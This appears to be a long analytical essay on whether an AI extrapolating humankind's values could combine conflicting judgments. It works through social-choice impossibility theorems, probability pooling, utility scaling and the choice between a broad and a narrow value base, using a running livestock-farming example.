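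Three tries would be enough to get any of the three outcomes on the livestock question. With 30 per cent reformers, 36 per cent non-enforcers and 34 per cent sceptics, the premise-based procedure gives the reformers' view, the median rule gives the non-enforcers' view, and the median rule with *q* in two wordings gives the sceptics' view. Picking one of three outcomes takes those 1.6 bits. The AI also wouldn't face only one set of views for long, since it would meet new questions and people would change their minds.

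Even when the views are known and fixed, the possible results are limited. Under the earlier theorem of List and colleagues about one fixed set of views (a "single profile"), the group must accept exactly the propositions that all members of some subgroup accept. The theorem's distinctive condition is neutrality, which requires that propositions with exactly the same supporters get the same verdict.

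The proof resembles that of the dictatorship theorem but uses neutrality instead of independence. If a set of people wins on one proposition, it wins on every proposition that exactly those people accept. As before, the overlap of two winning sets also wins, and the empty set never does. Adding supporters can't turn a winning set into a losing one. When everyone who accepts A also accepts B, "A or B" has the same supporters as B. A group that accepts A must accept "A or B", so it must accept B too.

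There is therefore a smallest winning set, and the group accepts whatever everyone in it accepts and nothing else. For the livestock base, this leaves seven possible results:

| Whose shared view the base adopts | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-enforcers | yes | no | no |
| Sceptics | no | yes | no |
| Reformers and non-enforcers | yes | no view | no view |
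| Reformers and sceptics | no view | yes | no view |
| Non-enforcers and sceptics | no view | no view | no |
| Everyone | no view | no view | no view |

Adopting one group's view overrules a two-thirds majority on one question. If the base instead adopts what two groups share, it keeps only one of the three majority judgments.

The theorem is less powerful than it looks. List and colleagues don't defend its conditions, and they prefer the usual approach of requiring a rule to cover every set of views.

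Neutrality also excludes little on a short agenda and too much on a long one. If every consistent combination of answers is held by at least one person, two propositions have the same supporters only if they are logically equivalent. Neutrality then excludes no consistent and deductively closed view, and any such view counts as the shared view of the people whose own views are compatible with it. But 33 unconnected yes-or-no questions allow about 8.6 billion combinations of answers, more than there are people, so some combinations must be held by nobody. Neutrality forbids the base to adopt such a combination, even if every answer in it has majority support, because it has the same supporters as a contradiction, namely none. No voter in Los Angeles County held the winning combination on the 28 Californian proposals, and it is hard to see why that should disqualify it. The better reply to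 the objection is that the makers don't know the views in advance.

### Letting the extrapolated people choose the rule

Yudkowsky wants people's volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". He uses the last part to cover the AI's power to rewrite or replace itself. So perhaps the AI's makers don't need to choose the rule, because the AI could find out which one the extrapolated people would want.

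The AI still needs some rule for combining their wishes about rules. Yudkowsky recognises this kind of circularity. We can't find the right definition of wisdom by asking what a wiser person would say, because deciding who is wiser already requires a definition. We have to start with some definition and apply it repeatedly until the answer stops changing. He accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as each would be a good place to live.

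If people judge rules by their results, the same conflict can recur. Suppose each of three candidate rules would produce the view of a different group: the reformers, the non-enforcers or the sceptics. Each group ranks its own rule first. The reformers care most about *p*, so they rank the non-enforcers' rule second. The non-enforcers care most about keeping farms legal, so they rank the sceptics' rule second. The sceptics care most about *q*, so they rank the reformers' rule second. Two thirds of the base then prefer the reformers' rule to the non-enforcers', two thirds prefer the non-enforcers' to the sceptics', and two thirds prefer the sceptics' to the reformers'.

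Perhaps a good rule should at least choose itself when a group uses it to choose a rule. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how little this test may settle. Nineteen voters rank four options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Counting first choices elects d. A run-off between d and c, the two options with the most first choices, elects c. The Borda rule, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, elects a. Option b beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, so a rule that elects any such option elects b. If the voters rank the four rules by the options they elect, each rule elects itself.

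In a worse case, two people rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule elects b, by nine points to eight for a. A dictatorship that always elects the first person's favourite would elect a. Two of the three people prefer a to b, so if the group used the Borda rule to choose between the two rules, it would choose the dictatorship.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that the problem is general. Among rules that elect any option everyone ranks first and that ignore the options' names, only dictatorships choose themselves whatever people's preferences and the rival rules are. Koray and Slinko think this test is too strict, because it includes rivals that no society would consider. If a constitution excludes rules that can elect an option when everybody prefers another, some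 rules other than dictatorships pass. But the dictatorship that defeated the Borda rule would still be a permitted rival, since it always elects somebody's favourite. Someone would also have to adopt the constitution before anyone could vote under it.

People may judge rules by more than their immediate results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy, who assumes that people value rules for their own sake, so some would object to a dictatorship even if it benefited them. Extrapolated people would probably care about fairness in this way, and if most of them favoured the same rule, little disagreement would remain.

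They could also face the dilemma again when choosing a rule for combining their judgments. Suppose that everyone wants a consistent rule that gives people an equal say and respects unanimity. Two thirds want it to decide each question separately, two thirds want it to answer every question, and two thirds want it to work however people divide, with each third of the base rejecting a different demand. Majority votes on each demand would approve all of them, but the impossibility theorem shows that no rule can meet them all on a rich enough agenda.

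Agreement may be easier among people who don't know which rule favours them. Yudkowsky imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist who was building a superintelligence. They can't persuade him to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate everyone's volition, expecting that humankind will come to accept Islam. The two sides agree only on this procedure, and they can do so because each hopes the result will favour it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* instead describes them as discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition.

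Extrapolation would remove that ignorance, since people who knew more would know how the base divides. The AI could instead extrapolate people who understood voting rules perfectly but had no information about the division. Its makers would have to decide what information to hide, and they would still need a rule for combining the answers. But people who couldn't favour their own side might agree closely enough that most reasonable starting rules would lead to the same choice.

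## Would degrees of belief and strengths of preference avoid the conflict?

The impossibility theorems concern yes-or-no judgments, which leave out how confident people are and how strongly they want things. Someone can be 70 per cent sure that animal suffering is weighty enough to limit what people may do, and can have a weak or strong desire for livestock farming to end. An AI that could extrapolate people's volitions could presumably work out these degrees as well. It could then combine them instead of yes-or-no judgments, and perhaps the contradictions would never arise.

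### Averaging probabilities

This reply largely works for probabilities. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) consider three people who are divided in the same way as the livestock base, and treat each "yes" as a probability of 100 per cent and each "no" as zero. The average probabilities are 67 per cent for *p*, 67 per cent for *q* and 33 per cent for *r*, which are consistent. Someone who knew that one of the three groups was right, but had no idea which, would hold these same probabilities.

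Averaging people's probabilities never produces inconsistent ones. When two possibilities exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Averages stay consistent when figures only have to add up, which was not the case in the GDP example.

Weighted averaging is also the only method that satisfies both independence and respect for unanimity when there are more than two possibilities to consider. Aczél and Wagner proved this in 1980 and McConway in 1981, as Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Independence means that the group's figure for a claim depends only on the members' figures for that claim. If A and B can't both be true, each member's figure for "A or B" is the sum of their figures for A and for B, and the group's figures must add up in the same way. Only weighted sums ensure this while staying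 between 0 and 100 per cent, and respect for unanimity makes the weights total 100 per cent.

For yes-or-no judgments, only a dictatorship meets the same two conditions. A dictatorship is also a weighted average, with all the weight on one person. It is the only weighted average that always gives 0 or 100 per cent when every member's degree of belief is 0 or 100 per cent.

Because averaging satisfies independence, the AI's makers can't change the result by rewording the question about enforcement. But they can't give ethicists more weight on *p* and political theorists more weight on *q*, because the resulting figures might be inconsistent with one another. People can also still shift an average by exaggerating their views. Dietrich and List prove that, unless the agenda is a single proposition and its negation, no rule except dictatorship both respects consensus and prevents such manipulation.

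### Premises and conclusions again

Consistent probabilities can still misrepresent the people behind them. Suppose that A thinks *p* and *q* are each 90 per cent likely, and B thinks they are each 10 per cent likely. Both regard *p* and *q* as unrelated, so they multiply the two figures to get the probability of *r*:

| | *p* | *q* | *r* (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 1% |
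| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If two unrelated propositions are each 50 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is 25 per cent, but the pooled probability is 41 per cent. Pooling has therefore introduced a correlation between *p* and *q*. Learning that *p* is true would raise the pooled probability of *q* from 50 to 82 per cent, although A and B agree that *p* has no bearing on *q*.

An outsider could reasonably hold the pooled view. If we think that either A or B is a good judge but don't know which, the truth of *p* is evidence that A is the good judge, and this supports *q* because A believes it. That reasoning makes sense when A and B are witnesses to some fact, but less sense as a statement of what they jointly think about animals and authority.

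The alternative is to average only the premises and derive *r* from them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop this version of the premise-based procedure. The group pools its members' probabilities for the basic propositions, then works out the rest with an estimate of how far those propositions are correlated, which can itself come from the members. If the AI treats *p* and *q* as unrelated, the two methods give different probabilities for *r*:

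| Whose views | Average of *r* | *r* derived from averaged premises |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 41% | 25% |
| The livestock base in equal thirds | 33% | 44% |
| One person at 90% and 10%, another at 10% and 90% | 9% | 25% |

If the AI ended livestock farming whenever *r* was more than 40 per cent likely, only the first method would produce a ban for A and B, and only the second would produce one for the livestock base. Averaging *r* gives a higher figure than working from the premises when people who favour one premise tend to favour the other. In the last row, both people think *r* is 9 per cent likely, yet the figure calculated from the premises is 25 per cent, which is a milder form of overriding a unanimous "no".

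Dietrich and List point out that geometric and multiplicative pooling, the main alternatives to averaging, can also fail to preserve independence between propositions. They doubt that a group must always preserve it, since people may just happen to regard two things as unrelated. They find it more plausible that a group should preserve independence when it reflects how things are really connected. How much animals matter and what an authority may do look like separate questions by nature, so the invented correlation does seem to be a problem in the livestock case.

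Another fault of averaging is that the result can depend on whether the AI averages people's views before or after new evidence arrives. If A and B learn that *p* is true and the AI then averages their views, the probability of *q* is 50 per cent. If the AI averages first and then learns that *p* is true, it is 82 per cent. Geometric pooling gives the same answer in either order. It multiplies people's probabilities for each complete possibility, takes the appropriate root, and rescales the results to total 100 per cent. For A and B, it puts *r* at 25 per cent.

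But under geometric pooling, one person who is certain that *p* is false brings the group's probability for *p* to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. If people between them rule out every possibility, the rule gives no answer, as happens with the livestock base when everyone is certain.

Dietrich and List think geometric pooling suits people who share all their information, as extrapolated people might. For people with separate evidence, they favour multiplying the probabilities without taking the root. If two people start from even odds and each reach 90 per cent on separate evidence, their pooled probability is then about 99 per cent. The same rule would give near certainty for eight billion people who were each 51 per cent sure, which would be absurd if they were all relying on the same considerations.

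In their recent survey *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no method suits every purpose. One option they discuss is to report a range, such as 10 to 90 per cent for *p* in the case of A and B. That is honest, but it gives the AI about as little guidance as it had when the base had no view.

### Adding up utilities

An AI also has to know how much people want things. Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, but choices between gambles reveal more. Suppose a person prefers x to y and y to z, and is indifferent between getting y for certain and an 80 per cent chance of x with a 20 per cent chance of z. If we set z at 0 and x at 1, y is at 0.8. These numbers are the person's utilities. The person prefers whichever gamble has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

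In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members choose by expected utility. If the group also chooses by expected utility, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Because of the indifference condition, the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. The expected utility of an even gamble is halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes, both for each member and for the group. The group's utility must therefore be a function of the members' utilities that preserves these midpoints, and only weighted sums plus a constant do so.

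AI developers already use this result. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training language models to maximise the sum of their users' utilities, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies it as the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences.

Adding up strengths of preference can't produce Condorcet's cycles, because it gives every option a single number. It also lets a minority win if its preferences are strong enough. In the livestock example, where the base is split into equal thirds, the total favours ending farming if each reformer gains more than twice as much from a ban as each member of the other two groups loses.

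### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on how likely each outcome is. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses a duel to show what can go wrong when they disagree. Each of two gentlemen thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. Both value not fighting at 0 and winning at 1. The first fears death and values losing at −5, while the second doesn't fear it and values losing at 0. The duel's expected value is therefore 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight.

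If we average the two men's views, the group gives each man an even chance of winning. It values a win for the first at 0.5 (the average of 1 and 0) and a win for the second at −2 (the average of −5 and 1). The duel is then worth −0.75 to the group, so the group opposes it even though both members want it. This happens because the averages combine the first man's fear of losing with the second man's confidence that the first will lose.

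Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* (1979) proved that the problem is general. If a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, its utilities depend only on their utilities, and it respects their unanimous beliefs and choices, then one member must dictate the probabilities. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) likewise found that, unless people have identical probabilities or identical utilities, sufficiently varied views lead to dictatorship or, under stronger conditions, to no possible rule.

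One way out is to stop respecting unanimous choices that depend on contradictory beliefs, as with the two camps who wanted a bridge for opposite reasons. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to respect unanimity only for choices that involve identical beliefs, and find that it can then average both probabilities and utilities. But averaged probabilities respond badly to new evidence, as the example of A and B showed. Dietrich proves that a group that also updates its views rationally has to add up utilities but pool probabilities geometrically, which again gives a veto to anyone who is certain.

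Critch and Russell (*Servant of Many Masters*, 2017) still respect unanimous choices and give up fixed weights instead. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Both would like the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, since each then expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

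A robot that adds the two people's utilities with equal weights will split the cake once it sees it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch and Russell show that no other fixed weights do as well for both people as the bet. If the AI's policy is to be one that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, the AI has to shift weight toward people whose predictions come true. If it followed the values of all humankind, people who were bad at predicting events would gradually lose their say over what matters.

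If everyone has the same beliefs, Critch and Russell's weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's sum applies again. Extrapolation could help a great deal here, since people who knew more would presumably agree on most facts, though perhaps not on whether chickens suffer. But it helps only if we treat disagreement about *p* and *q* as a difference in what people want. If *p* and *q* are instead beliefs about moral facts, extrapolated people may still assign them different probabilities, and then Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies.

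### Whose scale?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utilities get. Measuring a person's utilities from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 wouldn't change any of that person's choices, but it would give the person a hundred times the influence in a sum.

The obvious remedy is to put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. If the only options are to keep livestock farming or to end it, everyone gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so the sum is just a headcount, and farming continues by two thirds to one. Now add a third option, ending all human use of animals, which the non-enforcers and the sceptics consider much worse than ending livestock farming:

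| | Keep farming | End livestock farming | End all use of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Non-enforcers | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sceptics | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The AI now ends livestock farming. The new option came last and nobody changed their mind, but it stretched two groups' preference scales, which shrank the difference between the other options on those scales. Whoever draws up the list of options can add such an option on purpose to change the result.

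The difficulty came up early in discussions of extrapolated volition. In the 2011 post that raised Arrow's theorem, lukeprog suggested that preferences have a natural unit, the rate at which neurons fire. Wei Dai replied that most modern economists already work with utilities, so Arrow's theorem was never the main problem. The unsolved problem, Dai said, was that each person's preferences fit infinitely many scales, and using whichever one a brain happens to contain would be "morally indefensible". lukeprog answered that he didn't know how to solve that.

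Wei Dai seems right, because a person doesn't deserve a larger say for having neurons that fire faster, and an extrapolated person has no neurons to measure. A commenter called roystgnr added that if such a unit did count, people could rewire themselves to multiply all their utilities by 100, which would give them many more "votes" without changing their own decisions.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a later post on the same forum, argued that strengths of preference don't escape Arrow's theorem. It cited Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, who extended the theorem in 1977 to utilities without a common scale, assuming also that small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump. Qiaochu Yuan replied that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant, and that a sum breaks the condition in the table above, because removing an option changes everybody's scale. If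 people had actual utilities on a common scale, Arrow's theorem wouldn't apply.

Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if the AI simply added utilities and ignored scaling. gwern answered "utility monsters", beings whose utilities are so large that the AI would sacrifice everyone else to them. He thought people would have as much reason to become one as to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky agreed that the choice of scale was the big issue. He imagined an auction in which every decision-maker has the same amount of money to spend, which rules out utility monsters. People would also pay to prevent outcomes they disliked, so removing an option that wasn't going to win could still change the result, and he thought it should.

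His proposal is attractive because it gives people equal influence without claiming to measure whose preferences are stronger. But equal budgets are a choice about fairness, and someone whose hopes all depend on one question gets the same budget as someone with only mild preferences.

Amartya Sen showed decades ago that Arrow's limits loosen once comparisons between people are allowed, as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts, but this doesn't settle what justifies those comparisons. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) gives a clear recent answer. On its account, utilities are comparable if there is some common unit, such as an extra euro or a more abstract transfer, that adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else they have. Caradonna and Raines show that, for people who choose by expected utility, three well-known methods differ only in the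 unit: Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and Nash's rule, which multiplies people's gains. When preferences are varied enough, every valid sum is one of these or a simple mixture of them. Choosing among them still takes a moral or economic judgment.

The choice of scale has practical effects. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different stakeholders put on the factors that decide who gets a heart transplant. It scales each person's weights so that their squares sum to one, and notes that one could instead make the weights themselves sum to one. Under the first method, the weights of someone who cares equally about four factors are 0.5 each and add up to 2, while those of someone who cares about only one factor add up to 1. Under the second, both people's weights add up to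 1.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing utilities by adapting voting methods. It rates a policy for each person by the percentage of all possible policies that the person likes less. This puts everyone on the same scale, but the ratings again depend on which policies are possible.

### Can a right be a number?

The sceptics may just want cheap meat, but the non-enforcers hold that nobody may force a contested moral view on others. Expressing that conviction as a utility makes it one more preference to weigh against other people's. If the reformers are numerous or passionate enough, the total favours a ban. The non-enforcers are then overruled because other people strongly want a ban, which they think could never justify one.

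Giving the conviction infinite weight doesn't help. Even a one-in-a-billion risk of wrongful enforcement then outweighs every ordinary benefit, so each non-enforcer has a veto. If a reformer also gives infinite weight to stopping the slaughter, the sum is undefined.

Most non-enforcers would presumably accept a tiny risk of wrongful enforcement to save many lives, which is enough to put a finite number on their principle. But that number shows only how they would choose for themselves, not how much their conviction should count against other people's. Dietrich notes that utilities inferred from gambles may not even measure well-being. Scott Alexander, in a reply to lukeprog, worried that the brain's signals track "wanting", when extrapolated volition should start from something closer to "approving".

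Yudkowsky's rules need such numbers. If a determined 10 per cent of humanity can counter a lukewarm 60 per cent, each person in the minority must count at least six times as much as each person in the majority. That is easy to accept when the minority would lose their homes, but harder when they simply feel more strongly about *p*, because strength of feeling is no evidence that *p* is true.

### Turning degrees back into judgments

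Even if the AI manages to assign consistent probabilities to all the propositions, it may still need to say what the base accepts, for instance to write a law or to give a farmer a reason he can dispute. If it accepts every proposition that is at least 60 per cent likely, the averages for the livestock base lead it to accept *p*, *q* and not-*r*, which is the original contradiction.

Requiring a higher probability before accepting a proposition can still produce inconsistent judgments once enough propositions are connected, just as requiring a larger majority can. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, anyone who accepts every claim that is at least 99 per cent likely must accept that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win.

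Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, prove that, except in limiting cases, no rule for turning probabilities into judgments meets four conditions. The conditions are that the rule works for all consistent probabilities, gives complete and consistent judgments, settles each proposition by its own probability alone, and accepts any proposition that is certain.

This follows from the theorem about groups. We can picture a probability of 67 per cent for *p* as a population whose members each have consistent views and 67 per cent of whom accept *p*. Any rule that turns probabilities into judgments is then a rule for combining the members' judgments that depends only on how many accept each proposition. The theorem allows only dictatorships, and a rule that depends only on these numbers can't be one.

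An AI could choose whatever has the highest expected utility without ever declaring that the base accepts *p*. It could tell the farmer that the base's probability for *p* is 67 per cent, and he could dispute the figure. This is an advantage over a court, which has to find the defendant liable or not. But nobody in the original livestock base is 67 per cent sure of anything. The figure is the share of members who accept *p*, and an AI that hedged accordingly, perhaps by closing some of the farms, would be acting on an uncertainty that none of its principals feels.

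In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden rejects the assumption behind all these methods, that a group's attitudes should be a function of its members' attitudes. He thinks the group's attitudes should depend on its evidence and reasons, which avoids the impossibility theorems. This is sensible advice for an expert panel, but an AI that followed it would work out for itself how much animal suffering matters, and people's extrapolated judgments would be at most part of its evidence.

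## Would a narrower base, such as the AI's designers, do better?

Extrapolating only the values of the AI's designers would probably reduce disagreement, but it might not remove the dilemma. The designers are few, can talk to one another, and probably think more alike than humankind does, whereas billions of people will disagree about almost everything.

### How small would the base have to be?

List and Pettit's theorem covers any group of two or more, so a design team can't escape it by being small. Two designers who vote by majority accept only what they both accept. Their collective judgments never contradict each other, but they have no collective view on anything they disagree about, so they fail the completeness condition. Three designers can reproduce the contract case exactly.

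Four designers are safer than three if they all accept the link. A majority of four is at least 75 per cent of the team, and *p*, *q* and not-*r* cannot all pass when each needs more than two-thirds support. But if the team also votes on the link, each designer can reject a different one of the four propositions, and all four pass by three votes to one. With five designers, *p*, *q* and not-*r* can all pass even when everyone accepts the link.

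The makers could instead draw three people at random from the livestock base, with its equal thirds of reformers, non-enforcers and sceptics. The whole base is certain to contradict itself, but the panel does so only if it contains one person of each kind, which happens in 6 of the 27 equally likely draws, or 22 per cent. Otherwise at least two members share a view, and that view wins. Each view has a 26 per cent chance of winning. Every consistent panel leaves out at least one of the groups.

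Designers are not a random sample. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that people who work in AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. If the designers were all reformers, they would face no dilemma, but the same is true of a million reformers, because the protection comes from the members' similarity. A small group has that similarity only if somebody picks the members for it or they happen to be alike.

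### A single decider

Narrowing the base means giving up anonymity among the people the AI affects. Extrapolating a single designer leaves no other views to combine, but it amounts to choosing dictatorship, the only rule that meets Dietrich and List's conditions on rich agendas. Anonymity holds trivially within a base of one, but everyone else's views count for nothing. Similarly, a team that acts only when all its members agree is an oligarchy over the rest of humankind.

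Even one person has to combine considerations that conflict. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) calls this moral aggregation, and distinguishes it from social aggregation, which combines the judgments or preferences of different people. In the paper's example, an automated moderator must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the famous war photograph of a naked child, from a website. The photograph's nudity counts in favour of removal, while its historical importance and its place in the public domain count against removal. If the moderator counts the points in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it considers only the weightiest factor for each option, both options can come out equally bad. The decision can therefore depend on the rule for combining considerations, even when no two people disagree.

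A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she gives a third of her confidence to each of three theories, whose verdicts match those of the reformers, the non-enforcers and the sceptics. If she accepts whatever most of her confidence supports, she accepts *p* and *q* and rejects *r*. Baum and Slavkovik describe an alternative in which she multiplies the value each theory gives an option by her confidence in that theory and adds up the results. Each option then has a single score, which avoids the contradiction, but the theories' values must be on a common scale, just as people's utilities must be when an AI adds them up.

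The same theorems apply to a single designer weighing three theories, but they are much less of a problem for her because theories, unlike people, have no right to an equal say. She can simply follow the theory she finds most convincing, which is a dictatorship among theories. If she drops one of the three, she may be making a mistake, but she isn't ignoring anybody, whereas an AI that ignores the non-enforcers ignores a third of the people in the base.

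Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation can't replace moral reasoning and only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. This is a reason to doubt that a broad base would spare the designers any moral choices, but it doesn't favor a narrow one, since a team of designers also needs both kinds of aggregation. They also doubt that anonymity is always right. People might let someone choose lunch first on their birthday, and a phone that blocks nude images should follow its owner's morals, not an average. But these examples support giving people more say over what particularly concerns them, and livestock farming concerns many people besides the designers.

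### Designers who care about everyone

A base limited to the AI's designers might serve humankind as well as a broad one if their extrapolated volitions include concern for everyone. The answer depends on whether the designers defer to other people's judgments or care only about how well other people's lives go.

Suppose each designer wants whatever humankind would judge right. To find out what she wants, the AI has to combine humankind's judgments, so she needs a rule for doing that, and reasonable designers could favour different ones. Take the base with 30 per cent reformers, 36 per cent non-enforcers and 34 per cent sceptics. One designer uses the premise-based procedure. Another uses the median rule. The last also uses the median rule but counts *q* twice, because she thinks the use of force is the gravest issue. They then adopt these views:

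| Designer's method | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | yes | yes | yes |
| Median rule | yes | no | no |
| Median rule, counting *q* twice | no | yes | no |
| Majority of the team | yes | yes | no |

The team contradicts itself, even though its members have all set aside their own opinions about animals and authority and are deferring to the same people. A single deferential designer would be consistent, but only because she had chosen one of these methods. An equally deferential colleague could have chosen another and led the AI to the opposite decision on farming.

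Suppose the designers care about people's welfare but don't defer to their judgments. The designers' own views then settle *p* and *q*, and the AI is as consistent as they are. But a non-enforcer's conviction that nobody may impose a contested moral view on others now matters only because he will be unhappy if the AI overrules him, not because he may be right. The designers also have to decide what welfare is and whether animals' welfare counts, which does much to settle *p*. Steingrüber and Baum discuss the argument that people know better than experts what is good for them. If that is true, even designers who care only about welfare have a reason to consult people, although people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

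Most designers would probably do some of both. Yudkowsky writes that he greatly values other people getting what they want, among many other things, but that he would decline to help with certain things even if people's volitions agreed on wanting them. An AI that extrapolated only his volition would therefore defer to humankind up to a limit that nobody else had a say in setting.

### Choices that remain with any base

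According to Seth Baum, designers who want an AI to follow society's values must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because its answers would depend on how they set it up. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

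Using only the designers' values is still a decision about standing, or whose values count, and it leaves out far more people than the exclusions usually debated. Baum's hard cases for standing include children (about a quarter of humankind is under 15), future generations and animals. He suggests that farm robots that learned their values only from humans might continue to mistreat livestock, while robots that also learned from the livestock might treat the animals better or even conclude that people should free them.

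Values are hard to measure even when the base is a single person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A car designed to copy her driving will speed, while one designed to follow her stated view of how she ought to drive will save energy, and either could be said to follow her real values. In 41 studies of how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones, the discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity, largely because the researchers measured them differently.

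Extrapolation is meant to settle such conflicts, but Baum doubts that reflection always improves a person's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, which implies that humankind should die out. An AI that extrapolated only his values might act on that view, whereas in a base of billions it would be one among many.

Only the third decision, how to combine views, disappears when the base shrinks to one person. Baum finds that giving the AI a fixed moral theory doesn't remove the others. If the AI is utilitarian, meaning it tries to maximise total welfare, its designers must still decide whether future people and other AIs count. He therefore thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the AI follows society's views at all. That weakens the case for a broad base, but it doesn't support a narrower one. Baum allows that consulting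 society can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias an AI that follows them. This counts against a broad base, but anyone who wanted to influence a narrow one would have only a few people to bribe or threaten.

### Can an AI satisfy every group?

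Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single language model can be morally aligned with everybody. In their set-up, each group judges every possible action in a situation either acceptable or unacceptable, and a model is aligned with everyone if all the groups accept everything it might do. Their argument assumes that each group's standards are consistent, that some groups disagree about some action, and that the model can't escape by refusing to act.

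The conclusion requires a stronger assumption, because groups that disagree about one action can still agree on another. Reformers and non-enforcers disagree about a ban on livestock farming but might both accept paying farmers to stop. The conclusion holds only when no action is acceptable to everyone, and in that case it is true almost by definition. Two groups or two designers are enough to produce it, so it is not an objection specific to a broad base.

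Habib and colleagues next consider groups that each accept only their own favourite action. If a model chooses among these actions with equal probability, every group will sometimes find its choice unacceptable. They derive the equal probabilities from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about people who gain by voting dishonestly and doesn't imply equal probabilities. The model could instead always do what one group wants, but it would then fail the others. This result, too, holds even with only two groups.

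Their last result depends on the number of groups. Suppose each group rates its favourite action 1 and every other group's favourite 0.2, and is content if the model's actions average at least 0.5 by its own ratings. If the model divides its choices equally between two groups, each gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and both are content. With three groups, each gets (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47 and none is content. In general, if groups rate one another's favourites ε and need an average of τ, an equal division leaves every group discontented once the number of groups exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε), which is about 2.7 here.

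This is a real argument for a narrower base, since satisfying two groups seems better than satisfying none. But the result depends on the number of incompatible outlooks, not the number of people. Eight billion people with two outlooks do as well as two people, and a design team with three outlooks does as badly as a divided humankind. Leaving a group out also doesn't satisfy it. Its average falls from 0.47 to 0.2, and the model stops taking that into account. If there were a compromise that every group rated 0.6, the model could choose it and satisfy all of them, however many there were.

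### Does a group have a will of its own?

A more basic objection is that humankind may have no collective will for the AI to find. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, contrasts extrapolating one person with extrapolating humankind. One person already wants things before the extrapolation begins, so she can object if the AI gets her wrong. Billions of people don't want anything as a group until somebody chooses a rule for settling their disagreements, including their disagreements about how to settle disagreements. Some rules give any majority that agrees on everything its way, however narrow it is. Others allow a tiny group that values hurting people for its own sake to dominate. According to the post, neither kind of rule misrepresents the will of humankind, because no such will exists beforehand.

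The livestock case supports this argument, since the three designers in the table got three different answers from the same people. But the argument counts against any base of more than one person, including a team of five. It is also somewhat overstated, because most reasonable rules give the same answer when people are unanimous, so the choice of rule matters less the more they agree. The contrast with a single person is less sharp too, because her extrapolated view can depend on the order in which she considers the questions.

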